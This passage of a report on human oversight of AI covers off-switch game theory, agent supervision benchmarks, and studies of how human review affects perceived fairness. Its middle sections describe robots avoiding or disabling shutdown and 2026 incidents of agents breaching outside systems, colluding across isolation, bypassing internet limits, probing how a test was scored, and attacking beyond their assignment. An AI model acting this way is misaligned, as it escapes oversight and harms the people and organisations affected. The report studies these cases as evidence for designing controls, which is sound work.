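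They suggest two ways to favour obedience while keeping some of the benefits of inference. One is to choose the preferences that best explain the orders, without weighing them against prior assumptions. This robot will follow its first order if any set of preferences in its model would make that order sensible. In their model, its behaviour also stays the same if its designers misjudge how error-prone the owner is, unlike the behaviour of the theoretically best robot.

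The other is a trial period. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model, given only that order each time, would have led it to do the same thing. With a good model, the answer should nearly always be yes. If the answer is often no, the model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying. In the simulations, robots with this check did better than robots without it when the model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't.

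### When the AI's goal is wrong

A trial period can catch only the kinds of mistake its designers thought of. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what may happen with a mistake they didn't anticipate. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a human's goals from her behaviour. In Carey's example, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth +2 or −50. The human knows which value the risky action has. In 10% of cases, a programming error has flipped a sign, so the robot scores the −50 outcome as +54.

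The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because both of that action's outcomes look better to the robot than the safe action. The error coincides with the bad outcome in 5% of cases, which lowers the average value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the robot does harm on average however well the human chooses her orders. An off switch doesn't help if the robot treats a shutdown order as information about her preferences, because no preferences in its faulty model would make shutting down the better option.

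The earlier theorems don't cover this robot because they assume that it correctly infers what the human wants. If the designers instead program it to stop on command, regardless of its calculations, she can secure an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and shutting the robot down if it starts on the risky one. Carey would therefore prefer to rely on one small, verified piece of code than on a correct description of everything people value. He chose the 10% error rate for illustration, so the example shows how such a failure would work but not how common it is.

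A hard-coded switch can still fail if the robot can avoid it. In a variation of the game, the faulty robot takes a route on which the human never can press the button. Rewarding the robot for being shut down might remove its incentive to avoid the button, but a large reward makes even a properly working robot switch itself off. If the reward exactly makes up for what the robot would lose by being shut down, then a small gain or loss from avoiding the button determines whether it accepts shutdown.

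Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad examines, train agents to be neutral about how long they keep running. In a simple grid game, an ordinary agent learns to press a button that extends the game from two moves to five, which gives it time to collect both coins. A neutral agent is as likely to finish in two moves as in five, so it collects fewer coins on average, and its loss grows with the number of coins reachable only in the longer game. Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax". Whether it is worth accepting depends on how likely the agent would otherwise be to resist shutdown, which we can't learn from the game.

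### An AI that is too sure

Certainty about what a person wants is enough to stop an AI from deferring to them, even if the AI has the right goal. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) changes the off-switch game so that the robot first has to learn the human's preferences. She sends it a message containing comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. The robot estimates her tastes from these, then decides whether to use a new recipe, keep the old one, or let her choose.

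The human in this model has bounded rationality, meaning she reasons sensibly but within limits. She rarely makes mistakes when choosing between recipes she likes very differently, but often does when she likes them about equally. Benavoli and colleagues consider this more realistic than Wängberg and colleagues' approach, which treats a mistaken human as trying to get the worst outcome. Both approaches lead to the same advice if the error rates are the same, but the newer one explains where the errors come from.

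A robot that is uncertain about a person's preferences should always defer to her if she is perfectly rational. If she makes mistakes, it should defer only when the benefit of her knowledge outweighs the harm from her errors. A robot that is certain of her preferences should never defer to her if she makes mistakes. This last result is alarming because it holds even when the robot is wrong about what she prefers.

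Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot received 30 error-prone comparisons and estimated the human's tastes in one of four ways. One method produced a single best guess, as an ordinary neural network might, and the robot that used it never deferred. The other three also estimated how uncertain the guess was. The robots that used them sometimes deferred, at similar rates, and even a rough estimate of uncertainty was much better than none.

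The analysis treats every failure to defer as disabling the off switch, which is harsh. A program that orders paper without asking may still stop when somebody tells it to. The result is therefore better evidence about when an AI will ask permission than about whether it will resist being stopped.

A robot can also be too uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Extra uncertainty makes it more likely to ask but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. For example, a travel assistant that doesn't know what its user likes would ask about one Paris hotel after another because it couldn't tell which ones to suggest.

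### What the models assume away

All the arguments for deference in these models assume that the AI wants whatever is best for the human. If it wants something else, the human's refusal gives it no reason to stop. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI might not value learning about people's preferences, or might value it but not be certain of learning the preferences they actually have. Recent incidents with AI agents, which the next section covers, make it hard to take for granted that an AI wants what is best for the human.

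The models also treat the human's error rate as known. Benavoli and colleagues let the robot start with the correct distribution of the human's mistakes and admit that this is unlikely in practice. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which an AI that learns preferences will shut down when it should, including that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown. Reviewers like the clinicians discussed earlier, who sometimes overrode correct answers, wouldn't meet that condition. Error rates also vary with tiredness and the type of case, so an AI that measured a supervisor's error rate on Monday morning could badly misjudge it on Friday night.

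In the original game, the human knows everything that matters and is the robot's only source of information about her preferences. If the robot could learn about them in another way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, learn more and then decide. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study a version in which each side knows something the other doesn't. In one example, a user wants to delete some files, and her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI has code that works on only one version. The user knows which version she has, the AI knows which version its code works on, and all four combinations are equally likely.

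| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. Always asking is the worse policy in this game even though the user makes no mistakes and the AI shares her goal.

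The obvious remedy is for the AI to tell her which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision. Partial remedies are less reliable because, in some games, giving the human more information or letting the two exchange only short messages makes the AI defer less often under the best policy. The pair never does worse on average as a result, but a supervisor who sees the AI ask less often can't easily tell whether it has a good reason.

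The assumption that the AI estimates its own reliability correctly may be the most dangerous one to get wrong. In the earlier example with a harm of 200, suppose the robot puts the chance of harm at 1% when it is really 10%. It will calculate that acting is worth 7.9 and asking the fallible human is worth 7.5, so it will act without asking the human, who would have stopped 80% of the harmful actions. The true average value of acting is −11.

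## Approving and interrupting AI agents at work

An AI agent is a system that acts through tools, for example by running code, editing files or sending emails. A judge reviewing a bail score or a doctor reviewing a diagnosis sees one recommendation and decides once, but an agent may take fifty steps to move a shop's customer records to new software. The agent's supervisor can approve every step, watch and interrupt, or check only the result.

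Small error rates add up over that many steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and that one wrong step ruins the job. It will complete fifty steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. A supervisor who corrects 40% of the wrong steps and never spoils a right one raises that to 74%. But the break-even rate worked out earlier applies to every step. If the same supervisor also spoils more than 0.4% of the right steps, or about one step in every five jobs, the job is less likely to succeed than if the agent worked alone.

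Real agents notice and fix some of their own mistakes, so a mistake doesn't always ruin the task. Some steps also matter far more than others. A supervisor can miss dozens of clumsy edits to a draft without much harm, but missing the one step that deletes the only copy of the records could put the shop out of business.

Fifty approvals at ten seconds each take a supervisor more than eight minutes, and the supervisor can't concentrate on anything else between them. If the supervisor interrupts an agent halfway through a plan, the new instruction may replace only part of that plan, and the agent then has to work out which earlier instructions still apply.

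### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of the company's programming agent, Claude Code, provides some of the most detailed data on what supervisors do. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, which puts the user in the loop. Users can also switch on full auto-approval, which puts them on the loop because the agent continues unless they interrupt it.

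New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, chose full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

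Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent but have changed their method. That is plausible, although the numbers would look similar if people paid no more attention than before. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, and so has little need to interrupt. After switching to auto-approval, the user can stop it only by interrupting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but rose by only four turns in a hundred.

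According to the study, experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions may always have differed from those who gave up after 20.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. In another 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. The study doesn't count the errors that users missed, so it can't show what share they caught.

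Claude stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), while 11% of its stops were to request approval or confirmation. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic considers these stops a useful form of oversight but admits that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

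Harder tasks also get less human involvement among Anthropic's business customers, who build their own agents on its models. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. Part of the reason for the drop is that people don't want to approve several hundred steps one at a time.

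People also seem to supervise the goal more than the method. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

### Fewer interventions and more success

Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. These two trends alone don't establish that the agent did better because people intervened less.

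The more obvious explanation is that success reduced interventions, since people have less reason to step in when an agent is doing well. Anthropic was also improving the product throughout, and its staff were presumably getting better at giving instructions. Either change could have both raised success and reduced interventions. The two figures also don't describe the same work, because the success rate covers only the hardest category of task and the intervention count is an average per session. In addition, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

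The study can't show whether interventions help or hurt, because it didn't randomly vary when the supervisor could step in on similar tasks. Anthropic doesn't claim that fewer interventions caused the improvement. It argues against laws requiring a person to approve every action, which it says would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

The study's data support the claim about friction, because many users stop approving individual actions once they know the tool. But the data don't show how much harm either arrangement prevents. Anthropic sells the product and such a law would hurt its business, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. According to the study, software is also unusually easy to supervise, since a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. A lawyer checking a contract drafted by an agent may have to read all of it.

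### Experts who take over

*ProSoftArena* (2026) comes closer to testing intervention. It is a benchmark, or standard set of tasks, for agents that operate professional software such as Photoshop and AutoCAD. In one part, human experts watched two agents work in the code editor VSCode. In the takeover condition, the expert could take control at any time, fix a problem and hand the task back. In the other condition, the expert helped only when the agent asked.

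| Agent and type of task | Agent alone | Expert can take over | Agent can ask for help | Expert's time per task, with takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single operations | 55.6% | 100% | 55.6% | 16.0 seconds |
| GPT-5, complete tasks | 26.7% | 73.3% | 33.3% | 47.5 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-VL, single operations | 38.9% | 100% | 38.9% | 20.8 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-VL, complete tasks | 6.7% | 66.7% | 13.3% | 62.4 seconds |

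Letting an expert take over cut the average number of steps Qwen2.5-VL needed for a complete task from 44.6 to 12.5. On those tasks, the expert stepped in about three times with GPT-5 and four times with Qwen2.5-VL.

But the experts were doing a good part of the work. Across all the programs in the benchmark, a person takes an average of 14.8 seconds for a single operation and 83.1 seconds for a complete task. The VSCode tasks may be quicker or slower than that average, so the comparison is rough, but an expert who spends 16 seconds helping an agent with a 15-second operation saves no time. The test also had no group of experts working alone, so it can show that agents do better with an expert than without one, but it can't show augmentation or synergy.

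The test was also small. The percentages for complete tasks are consistent with a set of as few as 15 tasks. Both models are now well behind the best, and a stronger agent would probably leave the expert less to fix.

The results in the right-hand conditions should carry over better. Neither agent asked for help on the single operations, although they failed about half of them. On complete tasks, they asked an average of 0.2 or 0.3 times. A supervisor who steps in only when the agent asks for help may therefore miss most of its failures. Claude Code asks questions frequently, but Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous requests, and many of its questions offer a choice between plans. An agent can be good at asking what the user wants and still fail to notice its own errors, such as clicking the wrong menu.

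### Partners with something to tell

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents working alone with agents in an "equal partnership", where the human answers questions, comments on drafts and authorises risky actions. The comparison used 397 tasks in six areas, including airline bookings, coding and research proposals. Another language model, GPT-4.1, simulated the humans.

Partnership raised the share of tasks completed by an average of 8.4 percentage points across five models and the six areas, but the effect varied widely. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the success rate rose from 13.3% to 66.7% on research tasks but fell from 16.1% to 9.7% on airline tasks. The weakest agent, Llama-3.1-8B, gained nothing, apparently because it couldn't use the information it was given. In the takeover test, by contrast, the weak agent had gained the most, probably because the expert did the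 difficult steps instead of explaining them.

Some of the gain occurs because the simulated customer in the airline, shop and telephone tasks has information that the agent needs and lacks when it works alone. This makes the test realistic for customer service, but the test provides little evidence about whether a supervisor can improve on an agent that already has the facts.

Wu and colleagues also report that partnership raised the safety rate by 26.9 points on 35 tasks that involved protected actions, such as changing a booking. They count a task as safe if the agent takes no protected action without permission. An agent with nobody to ask can meet that standard only by leaving the action undone. The figure therefore measures whether agents seek permission when they can. It doesn't show that the person who gave permission would have refused a harmful request.

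More human involvement helped further in both areas where Wu and colleagues tested it, though less in research than in coding. When the simulated user also volunteered relevant information at a fixed point, GPT-4.1's success rose from 52.2% to 63.5% in coding and from 66.7% to 70.0% in research. Across models and areas, the agents that received the most human input did not gain the most from it.

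### What an interruption does to a plan

The best way to isolate the effect of interaction is to give the agent the same information with and without it. *REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 101 command-line tasks, in which an agent types instructions to a computer. In one mode, the agent received the full specification at the start. In the other, a scripted user revealed it in pieces, made corrections, changed some requirements and decided whether to authorise certain actions. The study tested recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

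With Claude Code as the surrounding software, the 11 models passed nearly the same share of tasks with the user (46.8%) as without (47.4%). But with the user, 17.9% of runs changed from failure to success and 18.5% from success to failure, so user participation seems to have helped with some tasks and hurt with about as many others.

Agents are erratic, so the user doesn't cause all of those reversals. In another benchmark, *DeskCraft*, by Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), one agent repeated the same ordinary tasks. It solved 28.7% of them with one attempt, but 45.6% at least once in six attempts. So some of the successes and failures that Liu and colleagues recorded would have reversed if the agent had tried again.

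The more detailed checks suggest how a user can disrupt a plan. Agents passed 98.8% of the checks on handling a series of changing requirements, but only 54.4% of those on keeping to earlier requirements and 29.3% of those on dealing properly with conflicting instructions. A programmer who asks for a new button may therefore get it but lose the password check she asked for earlier. User involvement tended to help on tasks with small additions that the agent could test itself, but hurt on tasks with many connected requirements.

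An agent's reply also doesn't reliably show what it has done. In many cases where the finished work broke a requirement, the agent had responded correctly to that requirement in conversation. A supervisor who gives a correction and gets a sensible answer still has to check the work.

*DeskCraft* tests AI agents on desktop programs for jobs such as video editing and 3D design, with a language model playing the user. GPT-5.4 completed 31.6% of the standard tasks and 27.6% of the interactive ones. The interactive tasks are different ones, built from the harder standard tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of interaction. On the interactive tasks, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6 did best when the user gave a specific correction and worse when the user interrupted the work. They did worst when the request was incomplete and they had to ask for the missing part, which they rarely did. Wang and colleagues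 think the agents commit to a guess too early.

Interruptions look much better in *When Users Change Their Mind*, by Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), which tested agents on 165 web tasks with simulated messages that arrived 60% of the way through. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 tasks with it and 22 without it. Only one task that succeeded without the message failed with it, and the other five models each had between two and five such tasks. However, the agents that didn't get the message were judged on the full request without ever learning it, so they were unlikely to do well. The test therefore shows that agents can use a late message, but not whether an early one would have worked better.

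When a late message added a requirement, Claude Haiku 4.5 also wrote about 44% more text per task, though it took no more actions. Nearly all the extra text was in tasks that it failed with or without the message. Zou and colleagues describe this as long but unproductive replanning. The person waiting may have trouble telling whether an agent is making progress after a correction or is only producing more text.

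### Whether supervising wears down the supervisor

These benchmarks last minutes or hours, and their simulated users don't get bored. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by two researchers at the AI company Hugging Face and one at the research institute Data & Society, argues that the bigger problem is that "oversight degrades the overseer" slowly.

To judge a single step properly, a supervisor has to know the agent's plan, what it has already done, which tools it used and what might go wrong next. Agents produce this information faster than anyone can read it, and the supervisor is usually also the user, who has a job to finish, so people take shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for instance, assume that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

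Repeated requests for permission lead to approval fatigue, where people keep approving requests but stop reading them. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, highlights a 93% approval rate in its discussion of Claude Code's permissions. As with judges who agree with a score, the approval rate alone doesn't show whether people checked. Finding out would require planting bad requests and counting how many the supervisor refuses.

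Over time, the supervisor loses practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators become less prepared to take over when a machine fails as the machine becomes more capable. A programmer who lets an agent write all her code gets less practice finding bugs, and after a few months she may not know the program well enough to see what the agent has broken. Beginners may never acquire the skill. The paper adds that companies often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals today could train later agents to produce poor work.

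Each step is believable, and the earlier finding about endoscopists supports the claim that skills fade. But the paper draws mostly on evidence from older automation, general AI use and programmers' self-reports. It also cites early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a very different task from supervising an agent. None of the studies it reviews followed agent supervisors for years to measure whether they catch fewer problems over time.

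In this account, people lose skill by letting the machine do the work, so the slogan also identifies the wrong activity as the cause. As with doctors, regular practice may help, and the paper's remedies include deliberate pauses, rotating supervisors and measures to preserve skill.

Anthropic's usage data don't settle the matter. Rising interruption rates don't look like a sign that users are becoming less attentive, but the trend covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so even the most experienced had used Claude Code for only a few months. The study of 400,000 sessions gives some reason to worry, because it found that people with more expertise in a subject got Claude to do more work per instruction. The people best able to supervise an agent may therefore get the least practice, which is a problem if skills fade without it.

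### Agents that exceed their authority

Agents are not yet ready to work unsupervised. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

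This figure needs the same caution as Anthropic's because it covers only successful tasks. It can't show whether people intervened just as often in the failures, and some of the successes might have happened without help. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people mostly get in the way, since the researchers kept intervening in long tasks that their company had strong reasons to automate.

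The incidents of 2026 give a different reason for control, because the agents were capable enough but did things nobody had authorised. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while taking part in a security test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

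Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also got into the systems of three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly. Then, on 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

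All of these cases come from AI companies' own tests and training, several of them designed to bring out dangerous abilities, so they don't show how often an office assistant exceeds its instructions. But they do give reason to doubt that an agent will stop by itself when it reaches the limit of its authority. Greater ability may not make it more likely to stop. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. An early version of GPT-6 Astra without its usual security safeguards attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

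When harm on this scale is possible, a supervisor can be worth having even if they sometimes block good actions, as the off-switch example showed. But this doesn't justify requiring approval for every step. Nobody could have read 70,000 messages between agents as they were sent, and a tired reviewer would probably have approved the harmful steps along with the rest. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's data from business customers appeared to be irreversible, so it may be more realistic for people to review only those, an approach discussed later.

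Stopping an agent also depends on noticing what it is doing. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. In September, OpenAI stopped the training run in question and then paused most other work in which its most capable models could use tools. The pause was much more useful as a form of control, but it also halted a great deal of work in which nothing had gone wrong.

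## How human involvement affects perceived objectivity and fairness

When a person corrects or stops an AI, others may judge its decisions differently, whether or not the decisions get better. A job applicant rejected by a computer program may believe that it applied the same rule to everybody and still think it unfair that no person read her application.

Perceived objectivity, as defined earlier, is about whether a decision rests on the facts and a consistent rule. Perceived fairness is broader and can include whether people got a chance to explain themselves. Trust, in most of the experiments below, means expecting the decision-maker to decide well. Legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to decide and that people should accept the result. Only one of the main experiments in this section measured objectivity on its own scale, and none measured legitimacy.

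### The machine heuristic

People who use the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut, assume that a decision is consistent and unbiased because a machine made it, without asking how the machine works. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, call this the positive machine heuristic. People who use the negative one assume that machines can't make nuanced, subjective judgments. The same person can hold both, and trust a program to add up expenses but not to tell whether a joke was offensive.

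The assumption that machines are objective is older than AI. Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, connect it to what the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison called mechanical objectivity, the belief that a machine shows things as they are because it has no values or interests. People once believed this of photographs and X-rays, even though photographers choose where to point the camera. Developers similarly choose what data an algorithm learns from.

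Telling people that a human took part in a decision could weaken their assumption that it missed nuance or their assumption that it was impartial. If software flags a post as hate speech and users learn that a moderator also read it, those who think software can't recognise sarcasm may be relieved, while those who thought the software had no political bias may start to wonder about the moderator's politics.

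In Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*, Maria Molina suggests using this difference by stressing human involvement to people with a low opinion of machines and the AI's accuracy to people with a high one. That might raise trust without improving the moderation. Her co-author, Shyam Sundar, says in the same article that people with too much faith in AI should hear about its limits. His advice is better if the goal is for people to trust the system as much as it deserves.

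These suggestions seem to come from the experiment reported in *When AI moderates online content* (2022). The researchers told 676 Americans that they were helping to test a moderation system. Each person saw a social media post and learned whether the system had flagged it as hate speech or a sign of suicidal thoughts, and whether AI, a human or both had made the decision. On average, people trusted AI as much as human moderators, but this depended on which assumption about machines came to mind, so an equal average can hide opposite reactions. Letting people give the algorithm feedback increased their trust, much as letting people adjust an algorithm's advice makes them more willing to use it.

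### Work for machines and work for people

The assumption people make depends partly on the task. Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, had 228 Americans each read one of four short stories in which either a manager or an algorithm made a decision about a worker. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how fair the decision was to the worker and how much they trusted the decision-maker to make good decisions.

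| Decision | Fairness, manager | Fairness, algorithm | Trust, manager | Trust, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning a factory worker to check a machine | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Calling in a barista at a few hours' notice | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Choosing applicants to interview | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Rating a call-centre worker from recorded calls | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

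The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but those in the last two are large. Lee had expected people to find algorithms fairer than managers for hiring and evaluation, because those decisions leave the most room for a manager's bias, but people found the algorithms less fair.

Participants' comments help explain why they found the algorithm's decisions less fair than a manager's. Some described the algorithm as unbiased and said it would treat all employees the same way. But many thought it would miss a good applicant whose résumé lacked the right keywords, or mark down a call-centre worker for a couple of bad days. Participants tended to call the manager's decisions fair because managers have the authority and experience to make them. These comments suggest that people can think of an algorithm as more objective than a manager and still find its decisions less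 fair, but Lee didn't measure perceived objectivity separately.

The barista's scores were low mainly because most participants objected to the short notice, which seemed unfair whether a manager or an algorithm made the decision.

Each average in the table comes from only about 30 people. Lee ran the experiment in September 2016, when software was far worse at understanding conversation than it is now, so people might rate the call-centre algorithm less harshly today. The experiment compared a manager with an algorithm working alone, so it doesn't show what people would think of an algorithm with a human reviewer.

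### What a reviewer adds

Experiments with a human reviewer fairly consistently show that human involvement often makes a decision seem fairer, even though people commonly think of machines as less biased.

*Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) reports the largest of these experiments, with 1,598 Americans. Participants read about three public decisions: where the police should search everybody in a small area for weapons, which students a school should admit, and where an immigration officer should send refugees so that they find work. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four procedures and used that same procedure in all three stories. Participants didn't learn how any case turned out. They rated fairness and accuracy separately, again from 1 to 7.

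| Procedure | Fairness, police | Fairness, school | Fairness, refugees | Fairness, average | Accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Algorithm, and a human who always analyses the case too | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Algorithm, and a human who usually relies on it | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 | 4.83 |

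People gave the highest fairness ratings to the algorithm with a thorough reviewer and the lowest to the algorithm alone. But the gap was only about half a point, and even the algorithm alone scored above the middle of the scale. Based on these ratings, a government that automated these decisions would probably not provoke outrage.

The procedure seemed fairer when the reviewer put in more effort. An official who usually relied on the algorithm made it seem only 0.2 points fairer than the algorithm alone, while one who always analysed the case made it seem 0.56 points fairer. The lender's reviewer from earlier in this report, who has three hundred cases a day, is much more like the official who usually relied on the algorithm.

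People liked thorough review largely because they expected it to be more accurate. When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach controlled for accuracy ratings, its advantage over a human alone became barely detectable. The meta-analyses described earlier suggest that people with AI outperform people alone, but that adding a person to a more accurate AI tends to worsen the results. An authority could therefore make its decisions less accurate by adding reviewers, while the public considers those decisions more accurate and fairer.

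However, people rated an algorithm deciding alone as less fair than a human deciding alone, even though they thought the two were about equally accurate. Controlling for the accuracy ratings hardly changed the difference in fairness, so expected errors don't explain the dislike of the algorithm. Proving to these people that it makes fewer mistakes might not be enough to make them accept it.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach warn that fully automating public decisions could make people less likely to support and comply with them, because earlier research links fair procedures to legitimacy and compliance. But they didn't measure support or compliance, and a half-point difference on a fairness scale may not affect whether people comply.

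Earlier studies of algorithms in bail decisions have had mixed results. In one set of studies, a representative sample of Americans preferred other expert procedures to an algorithm. Another study, with 600 people, found no difference in perceived fairness between a judge who used a "computer program" and a judge who didn't.

### What people think the human contributes

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, looked more closely at why a reviewer makes a process seem fairer. Their example was a system that Amsterdam had designed to find illegal holiday rentals but had not put into use. In an online experiment, 223 people read about a city that used AI to check reports of such rentals. In one version, the AI's result decided whether the owner got a warning letter. In the other, a civil servant looked at the AI's result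 and made the decision.

Participants rated the decision-maker on ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the owner) and integrity (keeping to acceptable principles), then rated the fairness of the whole process. The civil servant's involvement raised all three ratings of the decision-maker, and raised the fairness rating by about 1.25 points on a seven-point scale. The experiment had no version without AI, so it can't show whether participants would have preferred the civil servant to work alone.

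On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for benevolence was −1.68 for the AI alone and −0.49 with the civil servant, which is still below the midpoint. People who gave higher ratings for ability and integrity also found the process fairer, but benevolence made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for the other two. So the civil servant may have made the process seem fairer by making it seem more competent and principled. Alternatively, people who already found the process fair may have rated the decision-maker more highly.

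Integrity is the closest of the three ratings to objectivity, but they aren't the same. An official can have excellent principles and still judge cases inconsistently.

Yurrita and colleagues also interviewed 21 people who rent out property to holidaymakers. One wanted a human to decide because owners could then argue their case, even though some might lie. The chance to argue is a good reason to find the process fairer, but little reason to find it more objective. An owner who persuades an official to drop her case will probably be pleased with the process, while her neighbours may conclude that enforcement depends on how persuasive the owner is.

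Two earlier experiments that Yurrita and colleagues discuss found no significant difference in perceived fairness between AI alone and AI with a human. In both, the human supervised the AI, checking either all of its decisions or only those it was unsure about. In the rental experiment, the AI advised and the human decided. Yurrita and colleagues think this may explain the different results, though the experiments also differed in other ways. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach provide better evidence that the human's role matters, because they randomly assigned people to read about thorough or occasional review.

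*In Algorithms We Trust?* (Moritz, Witte and Gier-Reinartz, 2024), a hiring experiment from the University of Münster, found a similar pattern for trust. The 416 participants considered a company's hiring process from an applicant's point of view. They trusted an algorithm with a human in the loop more than either an algorithm or a human alone. Participants who trusted the process more found the company more attractive as an employer.

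The researchers had suspected that algorithms seem untrustworthy because they lack social presence, the feeling of dealing with another person. People who felt more social presence had more trust, but people overall felt about as much of it with the algorithm alone as with a human, so it can't easily explain why they preferred the combination. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its results concern trust, so they don't show whether applicants found the process fairer or more objective.

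### When people expect the human to be biased

Human involvement reassures people less if they distrust the person involved. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's police scenario, a senior officer who decided alone seemed no fairer than the algorithm. The officer scored 4.51 and the algorithm 4.50. In the school scenario, the admissions board scored almost half a point higher than the algorithm. The researchers suggest that the murder of George Floyd in 2020 and other abuses had reduced trust in the police, although their experiment couldn't test this.

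They also describe an experiment by Miller and Keiser (2021) that fits this explanation. Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer when they saw a picture suggesting that the local force had too few Black officers. In another study, students rated algorithmic university admissions as fairer and less biased than admissions by a committee. Lee's participants had preferred human judgment for a fairly similar task, so people's view of the humans in charge may matter as much as the kind of task.

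Pethig and Kroenung tested this idea in three studies of people choosing between an algorithm and a person, who was either a man or a woman. The first involved 76 unemployed women and 42 unemployed men, all white. Participants chose their evaluator and could earn 50 cents if that evaluator rated their chances of finding a job above another participant's. Among the women, 66% chose the algorithm when the alternative was a man, and 39% did when it was a woman.

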